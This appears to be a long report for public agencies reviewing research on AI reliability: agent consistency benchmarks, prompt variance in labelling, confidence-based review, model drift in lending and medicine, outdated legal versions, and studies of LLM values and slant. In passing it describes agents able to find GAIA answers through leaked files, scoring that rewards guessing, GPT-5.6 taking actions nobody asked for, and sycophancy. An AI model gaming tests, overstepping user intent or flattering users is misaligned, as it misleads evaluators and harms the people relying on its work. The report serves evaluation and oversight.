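An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it overstated the spread between runs, by a quarter when there were five, so every task with mixed results scored 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored 0, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36. The corrected score still tends to be a little high with few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its score from five runs will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

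### Twelve measures of an agent

The Princeton researchers took their categories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers already treat reliability as several properties that need separate tests.

| Dimension | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
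| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability as the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

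The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, a simulated airline customer asks for something like a refund or a new booking. The agent must look up records, apply the airline's policy and change the database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. τ-bench is much closer to the work of a benefits office than GAIA is. It is also small, because 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors and the researchers kept only the other 26.

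The protocol called for five runs of each task at a temperature of zero, where the model allowed that setting. GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each instruction, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also searched the records of the runs for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to check the customer's identity.

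The final version of the study blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. A file within the agent's reach contained the correct answer, some folder names revealed which test it was taking, and several websites hosted the full answer set. After these fixes, and with newer models added, the main finding held: accuracy rose steeply over two years, while overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

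The scores for individual models are more mixed. The figures below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
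| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Runs without a broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Claude 3 Haiku fails four runs in five but scores almost as high on consistency as GPT-5.2, because failing a task every time counts as consistent. An agency should therefore always check accuracy alongside consistency.

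The scores are also coarse. The paper describes five runs for each of the 26 tasks, but the scores match three, or 78 runs in total. If each task was run three times, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. The two newer models would then differ in consistency by one task, and the small drop in rule compliance between them would be one run.

By the same arithmetic, the number of tasks solved on every run was at most 3 for Claude 3 Haiku, 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2, and 18 or 19 for GPT-5.5. Most agencies would call that a large gain in reliability, but the consistency score hardly reflects it because the researchers designed the score to be independent of accuracy. The number of tasks on which the result depends on the run has barely changed.

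Agents are less consistent on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, against 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and actions makes it easier for an agent to behave the same way each time. They also find that agents tend to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which would make it harder for an auditor to reconstruct how a case was handled. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of reaching a solution.

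Rewording had similar effects. Most of the leading models kept nearly all their accuracy on τ-bench, since a reworded refund request still leads to the same few actions. Several models lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the misunderstanding.

Most agents also coped well with failing tools, but that test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the published procedure, the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about one time in ten, leaving an agent with a lasting fault on only about 2% of its calls. A departmental records system going down for an afternoon would be a much harder test.

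Rule compliance improved greatly over the two years, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common breach. The paper opens with real failures, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and concludes that its tests could have exposed each weakness before release. That is plausible, but the researchers matched the failures to their measures afterwards and did not test those systems.

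### Eight set-ups with the same accuracy

An agency that buys a language model has to decide how to instruct it. It might include worked examples, ask for reasoning before the answer, or mention the period the documents come from. These are all sensible choices, and two departments could easily make different ones.

Yorke compared eight such set-ups of GPT-4o on Prime Minister's Questions from 1997 to 2008. Human coders for the Comparative Agendas Project had already assigned each question to a topic. Accuracy against their labels ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different set-ups.

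The published counts allow a fuller breakdown of the 1,199 questions for which all eight answers survive.

| Result across the eight set-ups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All match the human label | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some match it and some do not | 215 | 17.9% |
| None match it, and the set-ups disagree | 76 | 6.3% |
| None match it, and all eight agree | 191 | 15.9% |

An agency that compared set-ups would find the 291 questions in the middle two rows but miss the 191 in the last row, which make up just over half of the errors of Yorke's default set-up. All eight set-ups use the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence that a label is right.

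The human label is not always right either. In one question from 2006, an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human coders filed it under law and crime. Five set-ups agreed with them and three chose social welfare, and both readings are reasonable. The model may have the better answer in some of the 191 cases. Others seem to reflect a systematic difference in how the model and the coders understand a topic. Of the 480 labels that the set-ups gave to 60 questions about public lands, 440 differed from the human label, and most of those went to international affairs or government operations. A tester who only reran the system would have missed this disagreement, because the labels for these questions were very consistent between runs.

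The previous section's two measures of conflict between equally accurate models can be applied loosely to these set-ups. Discrepancy, the largest share of questions on which any one alternative differed from the default, is 11.6%. Ambiguity, the share on which at least one alternative differed, is 24.3%. A department that tried only one alternative would have found at most half of the questions whose label depends on the set-up.

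Errors in individual labels matter less if officials only want the overall picture. Yorke found the same five most common topics under every set-up. But the share of questions about government operations ranged from 13.2% to 17.0%, and under three set-ups international affairs was the most common topic instead. The order never changed in the five reruns with nothing changed. If an official reported which subject MPs raise most, the answer would depend on a choice of wording that readers wouldn't know about.

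An evaluator can also raise the accuracy figure without improving the system. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The filter removed a quarter of the questions, including half of those on public lands. A supplier who quotes accuracy "on cases where the system gave a stable answer" should have to say how many cases that leaves out.

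The experiment covers one task and one model, which is now old. Yorke ran 17 set-ups, but usable results survive for only eight because the cloud environment that stored the raw outputs was deleted. The unchanged reruns took place five months after the main experiment, and the provider could have updated the model under the same name in that time. The 2.8% disagreement between reruns is therefore an imperfect baseline for the 5.0% to 11.6% disagreement between the default and the alternatives. The 24.3% figure does not have this problem, because all eight set-ups ran in the same month. A newer model would probably be more accurate and might disagree with itself less, but its figures can't be worked out from these results.

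### Choosing which cases to hand over

Inconsistency would be less of a problem if staff could use a system's confidence scores to find the doubtful cases and check only those. For this, the scores must discriminate between right and wrong answers, as well as being calibrated. A system that gives 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help staff choose which cases to check.

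Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. GPT-5.5's discrimination there is 0.720, which means that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time. Chance would give 50%. On GAIA, discrimination did not clearly improve, and some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident runs hardly raised the accuracy of the rest for most models. These results concern the confidence an agent states when asked. Customers can usually get only this, because companies do not give access to the internal probabilities of many leading models.

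Yorke had such probabilities and used them to simulate a review rule: staff would check any label with a score below 0.99. With the default set-up, the rule sent 36.0% of labels to review, and 83.6% of the remaining labels matched the human coding. So about two-thirds of the errors were among the labels sent to review, which is useful if reviewers can correct them. When the instructions asked the model to reason step by step, the same rule sent only 0.9% of labels to review and caught almost none of the errors. Across the eight set-ups, the share of labels sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

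Part of the explanation is that the procedure read the probability at one point in the text. When the model wrote out its reasoning, that point could come before the final answer, so the probability might have had little to do with the label. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it illustrates how a department could follow a written rule that people review uncertain outputs and still review almost nothing.

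The usual way of scoring tests also gives developers a reason to build systems that answer when they should not. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about language models in 2025. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this scoring, guessing is never worse than saying "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right.

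Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30. The second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The usual score counts only correct answers, so the first model gets 70 and the second gets 76. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will therefore produce more models that guess. But the second model also gave 24 wrong answers, while the first gave none. For someone asking whether they qualify for a benefit, a wrong answer can easily be worse than a referral to an adviser.

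Taking points off for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a test deducts *c* points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and the two models above would score 70 and 52. An agency that wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right should set the penalty at nine points. Choosing the penalty is a policy decision because it determines how many correct answers the agency would give up to avoid one wrong one.

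GAIA accepts only answers that match the correct one, so an agent that says it could not find the answer scores the same as one that makes one up. The Princeton study partly corrects for this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between stated confidence and the result. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average squared gap is 0.21 for an agent that states 30% and 0.70 for one that states 100%. Stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. But this encourages agents to be honest about doubt only if developers and buyers look at the Brier score, and the rankings used to sell models mostly show accuracy.

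### Longer tasks, real cases and newer models

Models may become more consistent as their accuracy improves. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks. By their formula, an agent that succeeds on a share *a* of all runs has an average consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 99% accuracy this minimum is 0.96, so the main remaining concern is the failures themselves. At 80% accuracy, average consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. Among public tasks, models may already read dates from forms with close to 99% accuracy, but they probably can't judge that accurately whether a claimant's account of an illness meets a legal test.

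Models are also much less reliable on longer tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates new models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this time horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 3 hours at 80%. If the success rate follows the same S-shaped curve for shorter tasks, the horizon would be under half an hour at 95% and under four minutes at 99%. These last two figures are rough because they are extrapolated a long way from two points, but they are a better guide than the 16-hour figure to what an agency could hand over without checking.

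A more serious objection is that these tests are artificial. In τ-bench, software plays the airline customer, and no one loses money when the agent gets a refund wrong. The Princeton researchers used one set of connecting software for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could produce quite different results. They also used GPT-4o to judge rule-breaking, and it can make mistakes.

Tests are closer to real use when they ask about real services. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, has tested language models with over 22,000 prompts about UK public services. An agency that can afford a test of that size has to choose between covering more questions and repeating them. If it asks 22,000 questions once each and the model gets 80% right, it knows the average accuracy to within about half a percentage point but learns nothing about consistency. If it asks 4,400 questions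 five times each, the margin of error is at most about 1.2 points, and the agency also learns how often the answers change. The second design seems better for most public uses.

None of the 15 models in the Princeton study came out after May 2026. Newer ones may do better, but there is little evidence about them. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR chose to score the runs. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 rarely goes beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody asked for, but does so more often than GPT-5.5. If a department let such an agent edit case records, an update could improve the agent's accuracy while making unrequested changes to the files more common. The department would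 notice this only if it reran its old tests on the new model and checked what the agent did as well as whether it finished the task.

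## Tests under changed populations, places and times

To study how a model handles changed cases, researchers fit it to data from one period, place or population and test it on data from another. Rerunning old tests can show that a system has changed, but it can't detect a change in the cases. A drop in performance on the new data is hard to interpret without also testing a model trained on that data. Suppose a model is right on 85% of claims in the district that supplied its data and on 78% in a new district. If a model trained on the new district's claims gets 79%, those claims are harder to judge, and retraining would gain only one point. If it gets 86%, the drop came from relying on the old district's data.

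Koh and colleagues collected tests of this design in WILDS (2021) and found that models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new data. In 2023, Gardner and colleagues released TableShift, a similar collection that uses tables of records from fields such as health, finance and public policy.

### Stable rankings, wrong probabilities

A model can keep ranking people equally well while its probabilities become inaccurate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 on LendingClub, an American online lending platform, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They measured how well the models ranked loans (discrimination) by the AUROC, the chance that a loan that defaulted has a higher risk score than one that did not.

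| | Tested on 2013 loans | Tested on 2016 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| AUROC of the 2013 models | 0.612 to 0.652 | 0.622 to 0.659 |
| Brier score of the 2013 models (lower is better) | 0.127 to 0.130 | 0.175 to 0.180 |
| Brier score from giving every loan the year's default rate | 0.132 | 0.179 |

The AUROC did not fall. The Brier score worsened by 0.047 to 0.049, but most of that rise would have affected any model, because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is closer to 50%. The last row, calculated here from the default rates, shows that the score would worsen by 0.047 even for a forecaster who knew each year's rate exactly. This is consistent with Shoeibi and colleagues' finding that, on the same test loans, newer models trained on 2016 loans had a Brier score only 0.008 better on average, about a sixth of the rise.

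The old models would still have been risky to use. Their probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, mainly because they reflected the 2013 default rate. The Brier score squares each error, and 0.077 squared is only 0.006, so an error of this size barely changes the score.

How much the error matters depends on how an agency uses the score. An agency that can inspect 500 cases will pick the same 500 highest-scoring cases even if a shift affects everyone alike. But if an agency approves anyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it would approve many people whose real risk is well above that. Shoeibi and colleagues removed most of the error by moving all the scores up together, which left an average gap of 0.5 to 2.9 points. However, this required the 2016 default rate, which a lender would not know until much later.

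The rise in defaults may be partly an artefact of the data. The public data leave out loans that were still in progress, and they do not give the length of each loan or the date when LendingClub recorded the outcomes. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the data are missing more of the good loans from 2016 than from 2013.

They also tested how large a change in the relationship between borrowers and outcomes had to be for their method to detect it, by altering some outcomes according to an artificial rule. Altering 1.5% or 4.6% of outcomes produced no clear signal, and altering 9.2% produced one with only one of the three types of model. A real change that affected one borrower in twenty could therefore have gone unnoticed.

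### How models age

In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), Xiong, Guo and colleagues found larger losses in medicine. They predicted suicide attempts within a year from the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and compared older models with one from the same year as the test data.

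They measure ageing as the share of a new model's advantage over chance that an older model loses. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if a new model scores 0.80 and an older one 0.75, the older one has lost 0.05 of the new model's 0.30 advantage, or about 17%. When the training data were eight years older than the test data, two of the five methods lost more than 17%, including one that used a single year's records. A method that pooled all the earlier years lost 12.1%, and the researchers' own method, ADAPT, lost 7.7%. ADAPT fits a model to each past year and finds the mixtures of these models that still work acceptably on current patients. It then chooses the model that does best in the worst case among those mixtures.

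The method with the smallest loss, 5.2%, also had the lowest starting scores. Its AUROC on same-year data averaged 0.730, against 0.815 for ADAPT. On these averages, an eight-year-old ADAPT model would still score about 0.79, well above a new model built with the slower-ageing method. A supplier who advertises slow ageing should therefore have to state the starting score as well.

Models can also become outdated suddenly. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015. On patients from 2020, a pooled model trained on data up to 2019 scored 0.888, while one whose data stopped in 2015 scored 0.824. The gap reflects both the new codes and four years of other changes, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the codes. A benefits office could make its model outdated in a similar way by redesigning a claim form.

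Xiong and colleagues also tested the Boston models on patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. On 2020 patients, ADAPT models averaged 0.800 at Duke, well below their 0.881 in Boston. ADAPT's overall averages on same-year data, 0.846 at Duke and 0.815 in Boston, don't show this loss because Duke's records begin in 2015, whereas the Boston average includes the harder years from 2010 to 2014.

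The study does not show how many alerts would be correct. To save computing time and balance the data, the researchers kept every patient who attempted suicide but only 20 others for each of them. This sampling does not distort the AUROC, but attempts are much rarer among patients as a whole. As the fraud example showed, a low base rate can make most alerts wrong even when the model ranks cases well.

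### Declining to answer

A system can pass unfamiliar cases to staff. Priye and colleagues, whose certificates cover systems that answer only when they seem reliable, also tested how such a system performs when the cases change. They used a collection of requests to a chat assistant, some outside its scope, and set a rule intended to keep at least 90% of the system's answers right.

When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, only 75.3% of the system's answers under the old rule were right. They then reset the rule, giving out-of-scope examples more weight in the data to match the new mixture. This brought accuracy back up to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests, and the method required knowing the new mixture exactly. When the researchers had to estimate the mixture, the system answered 68.7% of requests but got only 86.7% of those right, which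 missed the target. An agency that relied on such an estimate could wrongly believe it had fixed the system.

Reweighting does not help if the requests look the same but the right answers have changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of the system's confident right answers into wrong ones. With a 5% change, recalibrating the system on a new set of checked answers brought it back to 91.3% right, but it answered only about half of the requests. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system answered none. That is better than answering wrongly, but an agency that had already reassigned its staff would have nobody to handle the cases.

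An agency can recalibrate only if it notices the change. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that obtained the true answer for 5% of requests. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

Small increases in a system's error rate are hard to detect. If the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, an agency must check roughly 540 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it checks one decision in twenty, it will have issued nearly 11,000 by then. Looking at the figures every week while keeping the same overall risk of a false alarm would require still more. The agency would find out sooner if it checked every case for a short time after a known change, such as a new regulation.

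### When outcomes are late or missing

An agency often has no true outcomes to check a model's predictions against. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, writes that accuracy is hard and often impossible to calculate when a deployed model makes its predictions, because the outcomes are still unknown. He proposes monitoring how much each feature contributes to the predictions. For example, if income used to drive most fraud scores and postcode now does, something has changed even if the average score is the same.

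Other tools trace a change in a model's average prediction to its source. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) tested one on hundreds of differences between groups in US Census data. In a smaller example with breast cancer records, a model's average predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for the earliest ones. The tool attributed most of the fall to a rise in the share of samples in which one feature of the cells looked normal.

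This helps staff decide where to look, but it does not show whether the predictions are right. The average fraud score may rise because fraud has risen, in which case the model is working. The average may also stay level after a change in the law has made many of the model's flags wrong.

Some cases have outcomes that are never observed, a problem called selective labels. The LendingClub results, for example, cover only borrowers whom the platform accepted. In a hospital, a diagnosis may depend on a blood test that a doctor must order. Suppose doctors test 40% of patients, and a model is wrong for 10% of the tested patients and 30% of the untested ones. The error rate in the records will be 10%, although the rate across all patients is 22%.

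In June 2026, Ulichney and Coston published an estimator that reweights past cases and is meant to correct this figure before a hospital starts using a model. It did well in an experiment on intensive-care records, in which they trained a model at one American hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patient records were real, but the outcomes were simulated because nobody knows the outcomes of untested patients. At one of the three hospitals, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest typical error.

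With real outcomes, Ulichney and Coston could only compare estimates with each other. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the error rate recorded at the original hospital was much lower than their estimate for two of the new hospitals. If their estimate is right, a hospital that relied on the original figure would get a less accurate tool than it expected.

That condition depends on the two assumptions that the data cannot confirm, about how doctors chose whom to test and how patients' features relate to outcomes. In further simulations that violated either assumption, every method became more biased, including the paper's own. An agency can use the estimator to reject a system that looks poor even under favourable assumptions, but a good estimate is not enough to approve one. To approve a system, the agency needs at least some outcomes from the new place, as in Amsterdam's live pilot of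 its welfare-fraud model.

### Zombie predictions

Sometimes the relationship between features and outcomes changes because a government set out to change it. American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or commit a crime. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, note that many jurisdictions adopted these scores as a centrepiece of bail reform. They call the results "zombie predictions", because the scores are based on data from before the reform and don't account for any reduction in risk that it brings.

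Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain profile used to miss court, and the rate falls to 15% after the county starts sending reminders by text message. A score fitted to the old records will still put their risk at 20%. If judges usually detain anyone above 18%, they will now detain people whose real risk is below that limit. People in jail cannot skip a hearing, so their cases never produce the outcomes that would correct the score.

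If the reminders cut everyone's risk by a quarter, the ranking would stay the same and the county could correct the score by lowering every probability by a quarter. But reminders help people who forget their hearings much more than people who intend to flee. If the score does not distinguish these groups, adjusting the old probabilities will not separate them, and the county needs new data.

Old scores can also underestimate risk. The LendingClub models did so because recorded defaults rose. A bail reform could have the same effect if it frees people whom judges used to detain for reasons missing from the file, because the old records contain no outcomes for them. This could affect many people, since Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They also warn that the effect of such tools is hard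 to separate from that of the wider reforms that accompany them.

*Danger Ahead* gives a reason to expect error in a particular direction, but the size of the error has to be measured in each place. Even so, it is fairly clear that a government adopting a policy to reduce some risk should treat existing scores for that risk as out of date until it has outcomes from after the change.

### Language models and changed rules

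Language models have a similar problem with legislation, because their training ends on a certain date but parliaments keep amending the law. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested how accurately models could recite Chinese statutes as they stood at different times, using 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on earlier and later ones. Models also struggle to apply amended statutes. Han and colleagues tested this in LawShift (2025), and *TW-LegalBench* (2026) summarises their finding as a tendency to fall back on outdated legal concepts from the training data.

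Giving the model current documents solves only part of the problem. One reason is that an older law may govern the case. If a claimant disputes an overpayment from 2023, the 2023 rules will often apply even if parliament has since replaced them. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) put 312 questions on German statutes to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to study two kinds of error. A model may apply a superseded rule when the amendment came after its training, or it may apply a newer provision when an older one governs the facts.

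Prior and colleagues compared models working from memory, models with web search, and two set-ups that first identify the date of the facts and then supply only the provisions in force on that date. They conclude that answers are reliable only if validity in time is a hard constraint. In practice, software should remove versions that were not in force on the relevant date before the text reaches the model.

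A document store that mixes old and new guidance can make answers worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old document stopped applying helped the larger models. A department that adds ten years of circulars to a chatbot without recording which ones it has withdrawn could therefore make the chatbot less accurate.

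The current text may also not exist in a convenient form. Parliaments often amend a law by passing instructions, for example to replace "16 hours" with "18 hours" in a certain section, and somebody then has to produce the updated version. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some mismatches may be trivial, because the test required identical wording, but a small difference in a statute can decide a claim. Until models do much better, agencies should supply versions that legal staff have checked.

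Buyers can learn little from published scores about whether a system uses the right version of a law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test based on Thai law, reviews 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them the reference answers cite statutes, but only 9 record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a system on whether it used the right one. The paper also finds that most of the Thai court decisions it examined cite law that has since changed. A benchmark built from old decisions can therefore mark a system down for applying the current law.

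*LexKairos* (2026) takes a more useful approach. In one of its tasks, the model must identify which version of a named statute was in force on a given date. An agency could build a small test of this kind from its own most recent amendments by choosing questions whose correct answer changed and asking each one twice, with the facts dated before the change and then after it. If the model gives the same answer both times, at least one answer is wrong, and the agency can see this before a lawyer marks the answers.

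## Tests of the values and honesty of language models

Most questions about values have no reference answer that testers can use to mark a model right or wrong, as they can when they ask which version of a statute was in force on a given date. Testers therefore look for patterns in a model's choices. They have studied four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the choices reflect stable values, whether the model leans to one political side or towards the views of the person asking, what it recommends in an extreme crisis, and whether its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in actual use.

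### Stable values or artefacts of the question

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, present the main evidence that models have stable values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models had to pick one. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the two options. They then gave each event a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. If event *x* has average utility μₓ and spread σₓ, the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

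Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula fits badly if a model has no consistent ordering. If a model answered at random, one in four sets of three events would form a cycle like the one in the housing vote. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

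In the paper's best-known result, about ten American lives had the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such ratios by fitting the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, a ratio of ten means that replacing American lives with the same number of Japanese lives raises the utility as much as saving 100 lives instead of 10. If a model assigns only slightly more utility to saving 100 lives than to saving 10, a slight preference between countries can therefore produce a very large ratio.

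In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of countries, but added a midpoint, "No preference", to the answer scale. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally.

Khan and colleagues also put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. Changing only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a hiring exercise, the models rated cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of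 the six cultural dimensions.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that a model with no clear preference often picks "A" every time, regardless of which event is listed there. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, so their method allows for indifference. But it cannot show whether a model with a slight preference would decline to choose if allowed to. GPT-4o seems to weakly favour lives in some countries over others, but also to have a strong tendency to call lives equal whenever the format permits.

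Which of these matters to an agency depends on the task. A model drafting a reply about the value of human life can write that all lives are equal, but one ranking 500 applicants for 100 homes must place some above others, so a weak preference may decide who gets a home.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, go furthest towards reconciling the two results. They presented five models with 50 outcomes, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The overall ranking barely depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two of the tasks, and the changes were largest among similar outcomes, such as deaths averted in different regions.

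Trade-offs between outcomes changed more. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this gap is noise, because the largest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the smallest even if the task has no effect. The figure is also based on utilities rather than numbers of lives, so it is not comparable with the ten-to-one result for GPT-4o. Some of the changes are still hard to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it answered the bare question.

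To check whether ordinary rewording could explain such shifts, the researchers ran significance tests on Llama 3.3 70B in a related experiment on rankings of countries. Changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of the tests, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues' robustness checks mostly varied the wording and layout, so they were unlikely to reveal the effect of changing the task. Their software logs did change the context, but the model could answer without using them.

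On this evidence, large models have fairly stable broad priorities but no fixed set of trade-offs. An agency can expect a model to rate a nuclear war as worse than a budget dispute in any setting. But the model may weigh a child's illness against an extra year of waiting differently in a housing assessment than in a questionnaire, and contested public decisions are mostly about trade-offs like this.

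### Political slant and agreement with the user

Mazeika and colleagues also applied their method to 150 American policy proposals. They compared the models' utilities with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, using Llama 3.3 70B to simulate each politician's answers. Most models clustered close together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. Because the politicians were simulated, the results are better evidence that the models resemble one another than of how far they are from any real politician. This resemblance means that a department using a second model to check the first for slant may miss a slant they share.

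Measured slant also depends on the setting. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini found that it favoured the Global North, roughly the richer countries. Trhlik and colleagues asked their five models similar questions, including which of two countries has the more interesting culture. On the subjective questions, models from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and Anthropic leaned towards the Global South. All five models favoured the North more than their own average when the question came with no task attached, and less when they were writing a video script. An audit that uses only bare questions will therefore measure a model near the pro-North end of its range.

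Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions left out of the training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political slant visibly fell. This is good evidence that developers can change the political values a model expresses, including on new questions.

It is weaker evidence that the new values are the public's, because a language model cast the votes of the "citizens", whom the researchers drew from US census data, six for each question. Khan and colleagues tested how well models can stand in for people by prompting the models to answer surveys as residents of particular countries. With a standard prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and real people's was 6.1 times the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. With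 an optimised prompt, it was still 1.9 times. On these figures, a government would learn more about its citizens' views from a survey of another country than from a model told to imitate them. Even a survey of its own citizens would not settle how to combine their conflicting rankings.

A model with no fixed political slant could still be a poor adviser if it told each politician what that politician already believed. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. It is a particular risk in government because official guidance and training often recommend that staff tell a chatbot whom a text is for. Politicians also use chatbots directly. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with one, although his ministry says he has not used chatbots in his official role.

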